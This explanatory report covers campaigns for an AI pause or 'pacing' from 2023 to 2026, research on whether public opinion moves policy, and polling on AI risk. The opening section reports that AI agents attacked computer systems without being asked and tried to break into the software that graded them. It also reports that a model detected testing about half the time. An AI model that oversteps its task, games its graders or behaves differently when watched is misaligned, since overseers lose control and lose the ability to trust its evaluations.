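# Can public dialogue about AI risk move policymakers, and could an AI pause backfire?

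## What are people asking governments to do about AI risk?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, do most of that work. Since 2023, researchers, public figures and employees of these companies have publicly called for precautions against the dangers they see in it. The boldest proposal is a pause, a temporary stop or cap on building more powerful AI. Rodriguez (2026), who presents a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that people could still use existing systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini during a pause.

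Developers train AI systems on huge quantities of data instead of writing out their behaviour by hand, and they cannot reliably predict what the systems will do. Alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, may therefore fail in ways that nobody notices until the system is powerful enough to do great harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, describes two developments that made him more worried. The first is that AI systems have begun to speed up the building of their successors, a process that researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second is that in the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the software that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that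 within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

Others think the danger is much smaller. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that alignment was going fairly well, since companies had succeeded in making language models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Her critics replied that a system might behave well only towards people who have power over it. *Pause For Thought*, an account of the exchange on the blog Astral Codex Ten, leaves the question open. The disagreement depends largely on what good behaviour in a test can prove. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's 2026 model Astra could detect around half the time that it was being tested. This does not make Astra dangerous, but it means that good behaviour in tests, one of the better reasons for confidence, is now weaker evidence of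 safety.

### The public appeals, 2023 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, organised the first big appeal in March 2023. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and cover "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules, with independent auditors to check them. Developers would also work with policymakers on new regulators, liability for harm and the tracking of large concentrations of computing power.

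Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names at launch, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed, and by early May the total had passed 27,500. The total doesn't measure agreement on the details. In its answers to questions, the Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged that not every signatory shared all its views and that someone had maliciously added false names before the official release.

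In May 2023 a second nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, took the opposite approach and asked for almost nothing specific. Its *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence, which says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to make severe risks easier to talk about and to show experts how many of their colleagues shared the concern. The statement's brevity attracted people who had reason to avoid a pause letter. Fortune (2023) reported over 300 signatories on the first day. The list includes the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, a US congressman and several Chinese professors. The organisers described what they hoped would follow only in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, where the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for guardrails, new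 institutions and cooperation on the scale of the effort against nuclear war.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a new statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" with no fixed term. The prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon signed the statement, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and the Center for AI Safety later put the number of signatories above 50,000.

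Signatories disagreed about whether the statement called for a ban. One, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Russell said in the press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and only required adequate safety measures. The text supports both readings because it sets conditions for lifting the prohibition but doesn't specify who would judge whether developers have met them.

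On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The software developer Willison later saw 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers asked Washington to support work with other countries on the technical and legal means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI research that AI systems largely carry out themselves. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as the blogger Zvi stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, where he endorsed the request.

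Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the usual explanation for why people who could slow their own work ask a government for help. Each lab might prefer that all labs slow down, but a lab that slows down alone loses ground to the rest.

Amodei's essay of September 2026 went further than the letter and said outright that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps. First, frontier companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, so that outsiders could check what the companies are doing. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevents this. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China. Anthropic committed to the first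 step without waiting for other companies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed that the industry should pace frontier development.

Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He also thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could learn hardly anything about the dangers of later models from the ones available then. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed principles for legislation but still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The proposals include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before proceeding, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts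 and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

Critics attacked this position from two sides. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race is dangerous but asked whether the industry should police itself, and noted that the company proposing the rules was winning the race and preparing to go public. That is a reason to want the rules to come from someone else, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. People more worried than Amodei think he asks for too little. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged even the best practice at Anthropic far from adequate, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill in Congress to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently.

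Over three and a half years, the demands split in two. One set went from a six-month stop to an open-ended prohibition and the Sanders–Casar bill. The other, which the people who build the systems have joined, dropped the stop and asks for control over speed. Concern also shifted from the size of the next model to the use of AI in building AI. The need for tools to oversee development hardly changed. In 2023 the signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and in 2026 the industry's own employees wrote that the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace across the frontier (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

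### What a pause consists of

The word "pause" covers measures with very different effects. In 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organisation that promotes evidence-based charity, hosted a debate about an AI pause on the Effective Altruism Forum. *Pause For Thought* reports that the participants all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about what a pause was, whether it was possible, and whether it would make matters better or worse. They came closest to agreeing on enforcement, in which governments would ban models above some level of training compute (the amount of calculation used to build a model), monitor high-performance chips at home, and block their export to countries that did not take part.

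Nobody in the debate defended the simple six-month pause of the open letter, though several participants had signed it. Most people expected companies to need more than six months of preparation before their next big training run anyway, so the pause might stop nothing. The alternatives differed mainly in timing:

- A "surgical" pause would come just before AI became dangerous, when researchers had the most advanced models to study, and would last slightly less than the leader's head start. With rivals two years behind, the leader could stop for almost two years.
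- A "regulatory" pause, which the policy researcher David Manheim favoured, would last until governments had an agency able to vet new models as drug regulators vet medicines.
- A total stop appealed to those who expected a dangerous system to fool any regulator.

Belrose and others opposed a pause. Most participants posted their positions without debating them further, but some did respond to each other, and Manheim concluded from those exchanges that the two sides differed mostly in their predictions and hardly at all in their values. If he is right, evidence can settle some of the disagreement.

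By 2026 the proposals had become more specific. *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in the week after the employees' letter, describes four. The simplest is a temporary pause that requires companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training. A looser rule would reserve perhaps 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish, leaving about 5% for building stronger models. The publication requirement would discourage companies from passing off ordinary research as safety work, because they would be giving the results to their competitors. Another rule would let companies use an AI model in AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.

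The group's preferred design would cap risk, with outside assessors estimating each company's level. Its example of a cap is a 1% chance per month of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of control. The group calls that enormously high and compares it with aviation, where the US regulator tolerates a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It proposes such a figure because it thinks an unrestrained race would be far more dangerous. It also believes that the US government could impose some form of pacing today with almost no preparation. This is consistent with what the employees wrote, because they were discussing the whole frontier, including other countries.

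Rodriguez describes safety checkpoints, which let a company keep building until a model shows a dangerous ability, such as expert hacking. The company must then prove that it can control the model before continuing, so the delay lasts only as long as the problem does. But models can increasingly recognise the tests the rule depends on, and the rule takes effect only once the dangerous model exists and someone could steal it.

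| Proposal | Who stops | What stops | What starts it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, 2023 | All labs, by choice or under a moratorium | Training above the level of GPT-4 | Nothing further: at once | Six months or more |
| Surgical pause, in *Pause For Thought* | The leading lab, or several | Frontier training | Dangerous AI is close | Rivals are about to catch up |
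| Regulatory pause, in *Pause For Thought* | Labs in participating states | Frontier training | Nothing further: at once | A regulator is ready |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Everyone | Development of superintelligence | Nothing further: at once | Scientific consensus and public support |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Left open | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Frontier companies | Use of a new model to build the next | A powerful new model | 60 to 90 days |
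| AI Futures Project, temporary pause | US companies | All computing except service to customers | Government order | Rules for resuming are ready |
| AI Futures Project, compute shares | US companies | Most computing for stronger models | Government order | Regulators adjust the shares |
| AI Futures Project, older models only | US companies | AI research with recent models | Completion of each model | About nine months |
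| AI Futures Project, risk ceiling | US companies | Whatever takes risk over the limit | Assessors' estimate | A lower estimate |
| Checkpoints, in Rodriguez | All companies | Making the model more powerful | A dangerous ability | Proof of control |

None of these proposals relies only on stopping companies from releasing models. A company could still use an unreleased model internally to build a stronger one, which is the process that worries the 2026 signatories. None of the proposals would stop chip manufacturing either, although most would require governments to know where the chips are.

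### The ideal pause and the realistic one

In the 2023 debate, Belrose distinguished between an ideal pause, which advocates would impose if they could decide everything, and a realistic pause, which existing governments would probably enact after advocates had persuaded them to do something. She argued that advocates should judge their campaign by the realistic pause, because that is the one they would get if they won. This distinction applies to every row of the table.

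Belrose expected a realistic pause to differ from the ideal one in several ways. It would cover some Western states rather than every country able to build powerful AI. An ideal pause might extend to chip research, but she expected a real government to leave that research alone because the same chips are used for games, business and science. Advocates imagine the pause ending carefully and gradually, while Belrose foresaw a partisan fight over when to lift it and companies exploiting loopholes in the meantime. She concluded from these differences that a realistic pause would increase the danger.

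The distinction is sound even for someone who rejects that conclusion, but it does not show that the worst version is the likely one. Manheim complained after the debate that many opponents were attacking something supporters had not proposed. Some advocates have since planned for less than their ideal. The AI Futures Project had earlier described a plan in which international agreement comes before serious domestic regulation. In August it suggested that it may be good in practice to start with rules for American companies and try to widen them into an international agreement later.

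### From warning to precaution

All the appeals rest on a chain of cause and effect in which a warning makes the public more concerned, public concern moves officials to act, and their action makes people safer. Rodriguez relies on the middle of this chain when she says that the rules will depend on what voters understand and ask for. So did Holly Elmore, a campaigner who argued in the 2023 debate that advocates should take their case to the public because people in most Western countries already dislike AI. But the employees of 2026 addressed the US government directly, and officials who believe them can act without waiting for voters.

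The last link can break in two ways. A measure may fail, leaving the danger as it would have been anyway. *Pause For Thought* argues that when international agreements go wrong, they usually fail in this way, because states don't sign them or sign them to no effect. A measure may also backfire, leaving the danger greater than it would have been otherwise. To judge whether a pause backfired, we have to compare the danger with what it would have been if nobody had paused, not with what it was when the pause began. If the danger grows during a pause but would have grown faster without one, the pause has helped.

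If advocates fail, their effort is wasted, but if their advocacy backfires, the more people they persuade, the more likely governments are to adopt a harmful measure.

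## Do governments respond to public opinion?

Political scientists have tested for decades whether officials act on what the public wants, mostly using American data on subjects such as taxes, welfare and defence. They agree that policy matches majority opinion more often than not, but disagree about how much of that match is due to public opinion.

### How opinion could reach officials

The best-known way for public opinion to shape policy is through elections. If voters differ only in how much government action they want, two parties competing for votes should both take positions close to the middle voter's, because a party that moves away loses. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), point out that this may not hold when politics has more than one dimension. They also describe a version in which officials act on the judgement they expect voters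 to make later. Such an official might guard against a danger that few voters think about today, because voters would blame her if it came.

An election bundles every issue into one choice, so a government can ignore most of what voters want on any one issue and still stay in power. The public can also influence government through agenda-setting, the contest over which issues officials deal with at all. News coverage and protest can raise an issue's salience, or how much it matters to people compared with other issues. *Impacting Public Policy*, a student thesis that reviews this research, concludes that the media may seldom move policymakers directly but may sometimes do so through public opinion. Salience is also hard to measure, because pollsters usually ask people to name the country's most important problem, and the answers mix how important an issue is with how badly it is going.

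Both routes depend on what officials believe voters want. A legislator who has never seen a poll of her own district has to guess, and she may guess wrong.

### Does policy follow opinion?

*Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) compared changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979 with changes in policy. The two often moved together, especially when the shift in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. Gilens and Page summarise studies of this kind as finding that policy moves in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time. If policy moved at random, it would agree with opinion about half the time, so the connection is real but modest.

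The direction of causation is harder to establish, because people may come to like what their government has already done. Page and Shapiro found that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, but they warned against concluding that American government is responsive in general.

In 2003, the sociologist Paul Burstein coded the results of studies from major journals and reviews. Public opinion had a substantial effect on policy, especially on issues the public cared more about, and the effect remained strong when researchers accounted for the activities of political organisations and elites. But pollsters mostly ask about issues already in the news, where opinion is most likely to affect policy. For a later book, he therefore drew a random sample of policy proposals, whether or not anyone had polled on them. The results supported the more limited view that opinion influences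 policy on only some issues, and only partly on those.

*Democracy's Denominator* applies the same correction to hundreds of issues on the American national agenda from 1947 to 2000 and reports little or no relationship between opinion and policy. The optimistic and pessimistic results can both be true if governments follow public opinion mainly on the few issues the public is watching.

### Whose opinion counts?

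When policy does match majority opinion, officials may be responding to others who happen to agree with the majority. Gilens and Page tested this with 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes to federal policy. For each proposal, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among affluent people at the 90th percentile. They also counted the powerful interest groups for and against it, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

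The preferences of average citizens, the affluent and interest groups each predicted policy outcomes when considered separately. In a model that included all three, the effect of average citizens' preferences nearly disappeared, at 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. With the other two groups held neutral, a proposal had roughly a 30% chance of adoption whether few or many average citizens wanted it. The chance was 18% when one in five affluent citizens supported a proposal and 45% when four in five did.

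The study's data do not support newspaper claims that America is an oligarchy. The people it counts as affluent live in households with incomes of about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars, which hardly makes them a ruling class. Their views track those of middle-income people so closely (a correlation of 0.94 before correction for survey error) that it is hard to separate the two groups' influence with the model. In simulations with similarly structured artificial data, the method put average citizens' effect at practically zero in over a fifth of trials, even when their true effect was about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. The model also explains less than a tenth of the variation in outcomes. In the 185 cases where the two groups leaned in opposite directions, the middle-income group got its way 47% of the time. Some of that success arose because it opposed change more often and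 most proposals fail.

In 2015, Gilens and the political scientist Peter Enns disagreed about the size of the gap. Gilens objected in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that the affluent were twice as likely to get policies they strongly favoured. Enns replied in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this result came from about 5% of the data, and that closing the gap would have changed about 20 outcomes in more than two decades.

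A decade later, Enns (2026) found a deeper problem in Gilens's earlier work, which had looked only at proposals on which income groups differed by more than ten percentage points. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* shows that this restriction can create an illusion known as Simpson's paradox. At any given level of support, proposals that the affluent liked more than the poor did were more likely to pass. In the restricted data, those proposals cluster where poor people's support was low. This raises the pass rate there and hides the link between what the poor wanted and what they got.

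To test Gilens's method, Enns simulated a government that gave rich and poor equal weight. The method gave an estimated effect of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as its estimates for the real United States. Adjusting for the difference in pass rates changed the real estimates to 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent. This does not prove that the two groups have equal influence, because the corrected method also showed influence for both groups in simulations where policy followed only one. Enns concludes that we cannot tell from the data which income group officials respond to. When he analyzed the public as a whole, public support and the positions of business groups both predicted policy, with effects too similar to distinguish.

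Both sides of the dispute accept that organised interests affect the outcome and that change of any kind is difficult. For anyone seeking a new restriction on an industry, these points matter more than the dispute itself. Gilens and Page found that even when the affluent and interest groups both strongly favoured a proposal, the government adopted it only about 56% of the time.

### What officials believe voters want

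The cleanest causal evidence comes from a 2008 experiment in New Mexico. The political scientists Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people about the governor's spending proposals for a special summer session of the state legislature, then sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted than the ones who received nothing. Because the recipients were chosen at random, wealth, lobbying and the legislators' own views can't easily explain the difference.

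The study covered one session in one state, on a question where legislators knew little about local opinion beforehand. Coppock later claimed that the effect was nearly twice as large because informed legislators influenced their colleagues, but in *Information Spillovers* (2016) he traced that finding to a coding error and withdrew it.

Many legislators don't know what their voters think, so sending them polls could make a difference. Broockman and Skovron (2017), in *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, surveyed 3,765 American politicians in 2012 and 2014 about opinion in their constituencies on nine issues. Politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans accounted for much of the error. An earlier version of the study, quoted in Washington Monthly, put the error at over 20 percentage points among conservative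 politicians and found no sign that campaigns or elections corrected it.

The conservative bias in elites' perceptions of the public may not be general. In *Elites Misperceive the Public*, a Niskanen Center interview about later research, the researcher reports that elites have a large and persistent tendency to think the public agrees with them, and the interviewer observes that the results give less support to an overall conservative bias. *Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate* reports that when researchers prompted officials to stop projecting their own views, the officials overestimated support for their favoured policies less but were no better at identifying the majority view.

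Besides persuading people, campaigns can try to correct these errors by showing officials what the public already thinks. A majority may have little influence until officials know it exists.

### Nuclear fallout and the 1963 test ban

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini Atoll with more than twice the force its designers had predicted. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September. More than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against hydrogen bombs. The American chemist Linus Pauling collected signatures from over 9,000 scientists calling for an end to testing. In St Louis, volunteers gathered children's baby teeth so that researchers could measure strontium-90, which passes from fallout through milk into bone. In November 1961, women demonstrated against testing in dozens of American cities.

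Officials moved slowly, and not always in the direction protesters wanted. Adlai Stevenson proposed an end to hydrogen bomb tests when he ran for president in 1956, and lost heavily. The nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States followed. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The US Senate approved it 80 to 19.

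Fear of fallout made testing a political problem, but governments had other reasons to sign the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened the leaders, and both superpowers wanted to make it harder for more countries to get the bomb. The treaty also let them keep testing underground, and each conducted more tests after it than before. Each could detect the other's atmospheric explosions from a distance, whereas talks on a complete ban had stalled over how many inspections to allow on Soviet soil.

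Policy also partly shaped public opinion. In the summer of 1963, President Kennedy encouraged a citizens' committee to build support for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which he had just negotiated. The best evidence of public influence is that the treaty dealt with fallout, which people feared, but did not restrain the arms race. However, a government that cared only about its weapons programme might have signed the same treaty.

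### The nuclear freeze

The freeze campaign aimed to stop the nuclear arms race itself. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 up to a million people rallied in New York. The proposal was simple enough to put on a ballot, and that autumn voters approved it in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it. Polls generally found around 70% in favour.

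The House of Representatives passed a nuclear freeze resolution in May 1983, by 278 votes to 149, but it was not binding and the Senate rejected a freeze. President Reagan opposed a freeze throughout. In 1984 he carried 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported one. Many people who told pollsters they wanted a freeze must therefore have voted for Reagan. New American missiles arrived in western Europe on schedule in late 1983, despite some of the largest demonstrations the continent had seen.

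The nuclear freeze never took effect, so the case for the movement's influence rests on other events of the period. Congress restricted the MX, a new long-range missile. Reagan softened his language about the Soviet Union in January 1984, and in 1987 he signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles. Each of these events has another possible explanation. Reagan had long disliked nuclear weapons, and in 1981 he had proposed eliminating the missiles that the treaty later abolished. Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted a deal, became the Soviet leader in 1985. Reagan's supporters credit the military build-up that the freeze would have stopped.

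In March 1983 Reagan announced a research programme to defend the country against missiles, and presented it as a way out of living under nuclear threat. The campaigners did not want this programme. Even if fear of nuclear war pushed officials to act, the campaigners did not get to choose what officials did.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a calculation suggesting that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would drift upwards and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Although nobody had yet observed the damage, Americans began to avoid aerosol sprays, and in 1975 the manufacturer S. C. Johnson announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols. The federal government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. Pumps and other propellants could do the same job, often more cheaply.

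Public interest then faded, while the use of CFCs in other products grew. The next push for regulation came largely from specialists. An environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1984 to make it regulate them, and officials at the agency and the State Department pressed for an international agreement. In May 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole, which put the subject back in the news. In September 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, said it would support international limits.

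A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They signed before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the hole. In 1990 they agreed to phase the chemicals out altogether.

Consumers have a strong claim to the first success, since they changed what they bought before the government regulated manufacturers. Their part in the protocol is less clear. DuPont already faced rules at home and had reason to want the same rules for its foreign competitors, and it could expect to sell the substitutes. Britain and France, whose producers had more to lose, resisted deep cuts for much of the negotiation. Producers' interests, scientific evidence and American diplomacy might have led to a treaty even if the public had paid much less attention, though perhaps a later or weaker one.

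### Which conditions recur?

In all the campaigns, the issue was salient and people wanted something specific stopped, whether it was open-air tests, new weapons or spray cans that used CFCs. These conditions were not enough for success, since the freeze campaign had the simplest demand and the largest crowds but failed to get its measure adopted.

The campaigns differed more in how hard their demands were to meet and who opposed them. Weapons laboratories could move their tests underground, and aerosol makers could change propellants. By 1987 the largest CFC producer had stopped fighting limits. The freeze offered no substitute for the weapons it would have halted, and a popular president opposed it. This fits the statistical finding that organised interests affect outcomes, but three famous campaigns are too few to show how much each condition contributed. Looking only at campaigns that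 people still remember also leaves out those that drew crowds but did not change policy.

The strongest causal evidence is for the narrowest claim, that legislators sometimes vote differently when they learn what their constituents want. The large surveys of policy show a connection between opinion and outcomes but don't rule out other causes. The evidence for the campaigns' influence is mostly timing, and there were several other pressures at the same time in 1963, 1983 and 1987.

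## What does the public think about AI risk, and do warnings change it?

Pollsters asked Americans several times in 2026 whether AI was developing too fast, and each time a majority said yes. But when people name the issues that matter most to them, they put other subjects first. Research on American policy suggests that governments follow public opinion mainly on the few issues the public is watching, which would weaken the majority's influence on AI.

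### What people told pollsters in 2026

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of US adults surveyed in February said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% were not sure. Later polls were similar. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans said "too fast". In an Associated Press-NORC poll published in October, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% were content with the pace and 8% found it too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

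People who think AI is moving too fast do not necessarily want a pause. For CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), YouGov interviewed 2,051 US adults in mid-September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. Respondents wanted AI to slow down, but very few wanted to stop it completely, and most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. A coordinated pause, which all leading developers or states accept together, would reconcile those two wishes more easily than a unilateral one.

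It is unclear whether concern is becoming partisan. YouGov found at the start of June that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. The gap was much wider in the Associated Press-NORC poll, with about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans. President Trump's opposition to slowing AI might have driven the parties apart over the summer. But CBS News found in September that views did not closely follow party or age, so the wider gap may come from differences between the polls.

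About eight in ten people in the Associated Press-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. People agree less on who should make the rules. In a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters, reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 28% chose the industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that majorities in every age group expect government policy to fall short. Advocates of a pause are therefore asking the government to act for people who want AI controlled but doubt that the government will do it well.

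RAi UK (2026), a research programme on responsible AI, concluded that people in Britain are becoming more cautious about AI, though they still see benefits. It based this on a June survey of 2,055 adults, which it commissioned with King's College London.

### How wording changes the answer

Majorities grow when respondents have only two options. In the Fox News survey, eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to managing AI's risks, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. In another poll, reported in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), 77% said businesses should get AI right even if progress is slower, and 23% said they should advance rapidly despite possible errors. Both polls set care against haste, which few people will defend. Fox mentioned a possible drawback of going slowly, but neither poll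 asked people to give up something they would notice, such as an earlier medical treatment.

Offering a middle option can also change survey results. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviews surveys from many countries. In an American survey from October 2023, 49% of respondents thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits and 34% thought the opposite. But another survey, from January 2023, let people answer that AI would do equal amounts of harm and good, and 46% chose that answer. Many people expect both harm and benefit. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 69.5% of Americans expect the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% expect valuable ones.

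In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 Americans for the think tank AI Policy Institute, 72% already wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, as Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported. It is less clear whether people have become more worried since then. Fox News found that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, seven points more than two years earlier. But Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI improved over roughly the same period, then cooled in 2026, with the drop largest among young adults.

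These trends conflict partly because pollsters ask about different things. Dreksler and colleagues found that small changes in terminology can produce very different answers, and that as of April 2025 the United States had no comprehensive, long-running survey of attitudes to AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) partly fills this gap by putting the same core questions to about 1,300 adults in the winter and again in the summer. But it starts in 2026, too late to measure how the open letters of 2023 affected public opinion.

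### Agreement without priority

The economy, healthcare and the Iran war were American voters' top priorities in October, according to Saad's (2026) Gallup report, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems a year after the survey, so AI may rank higher now.

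Even people who take the danger seriously may give it little thought. The essay *Effective AI Outreach* cites a 2023 survey in which 22% of American adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. In the same survey, 72% worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life. People can believe in a distant danger without dwelling on it, as many do with nuclear war, so the two figures can be compatible, although the essay treats them as inconsistent.

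Lists of issues may also understate how much AI matters to people, because a worker who fears that software will replace her may tell a pollster that her main concern is the economy. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) shows the share of adults who call unemployment a very big national problem rising from 25% in February 2025 to 36% in April 2026, although AI is only one possible reason. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, voters who were asked to choose leaned towards economic disruption as a greater worry than AI escaping human control. AI could therefore become a leading election issue even if loss of control does not.

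### Who thinks of AI when asked about extinction?

Most polls mention AI and then ask how people feel about it. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation concerned with public awareness of extinction risks, avoids this prompt in *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. It asks people to list, from most to least probable, three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". It counts people as aware of the risk if they name AI, robots or computers, but not if they name only "technology".

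The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% after the summer of 2026. The Observatory recruits 300 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. These people may spend more time online and hear more about AI than the average American. The Observatory says that some participants don't take the questions seriously, and it does not consider the 34% very meaningful on its own.

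The change over time is more informative, because the question and the recruiting method stay the same. If each survey had been a random sample of 300, the rise from 24% to 34% would have a margin of error of about 7 points, so the rise is probably real among the people Prolific reaches. The Observatory also believes awareness is growing faster than before, but that comparison involves three small surveys, and the difference could be due to chance.

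The timing does not support the idea that public statements caused most of the rise. The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement and the newspaper coverage that followed came between the April 2023 and April 2024 surveys, when the share rose by only three points, less than the margin of error. The larger rise in 2026 coincided with rapid technical progress and attacks by AI agents, which the Observatory thinks may have caused it. Warnings appeared in the same months, so the series cannot separate their effect from that of the events.

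The measure also doesn't track how concerned people are, because it records only whether they rank AI among the three most likely dangers. A person who puts AI third, after nuclear war and an asteroid, counts as aware even if she thinks all three are nearly impossible, and someone who knows the arguments well can still count as unaware if she considers three other dangers more likely.

### What extinction warnings do to concern

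Randomised experiments can separate the effect of a warning from that of events. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 Prolific participants in the United States and Britain. Participants in the treatment groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a catastrophic threat, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

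They wanted to test a common complaint about extinction warnings. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of a future AI doomsday gets in the way of dealing with harms AI does today. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, quotes that editorial and a similar piece in the *Washington Post*.

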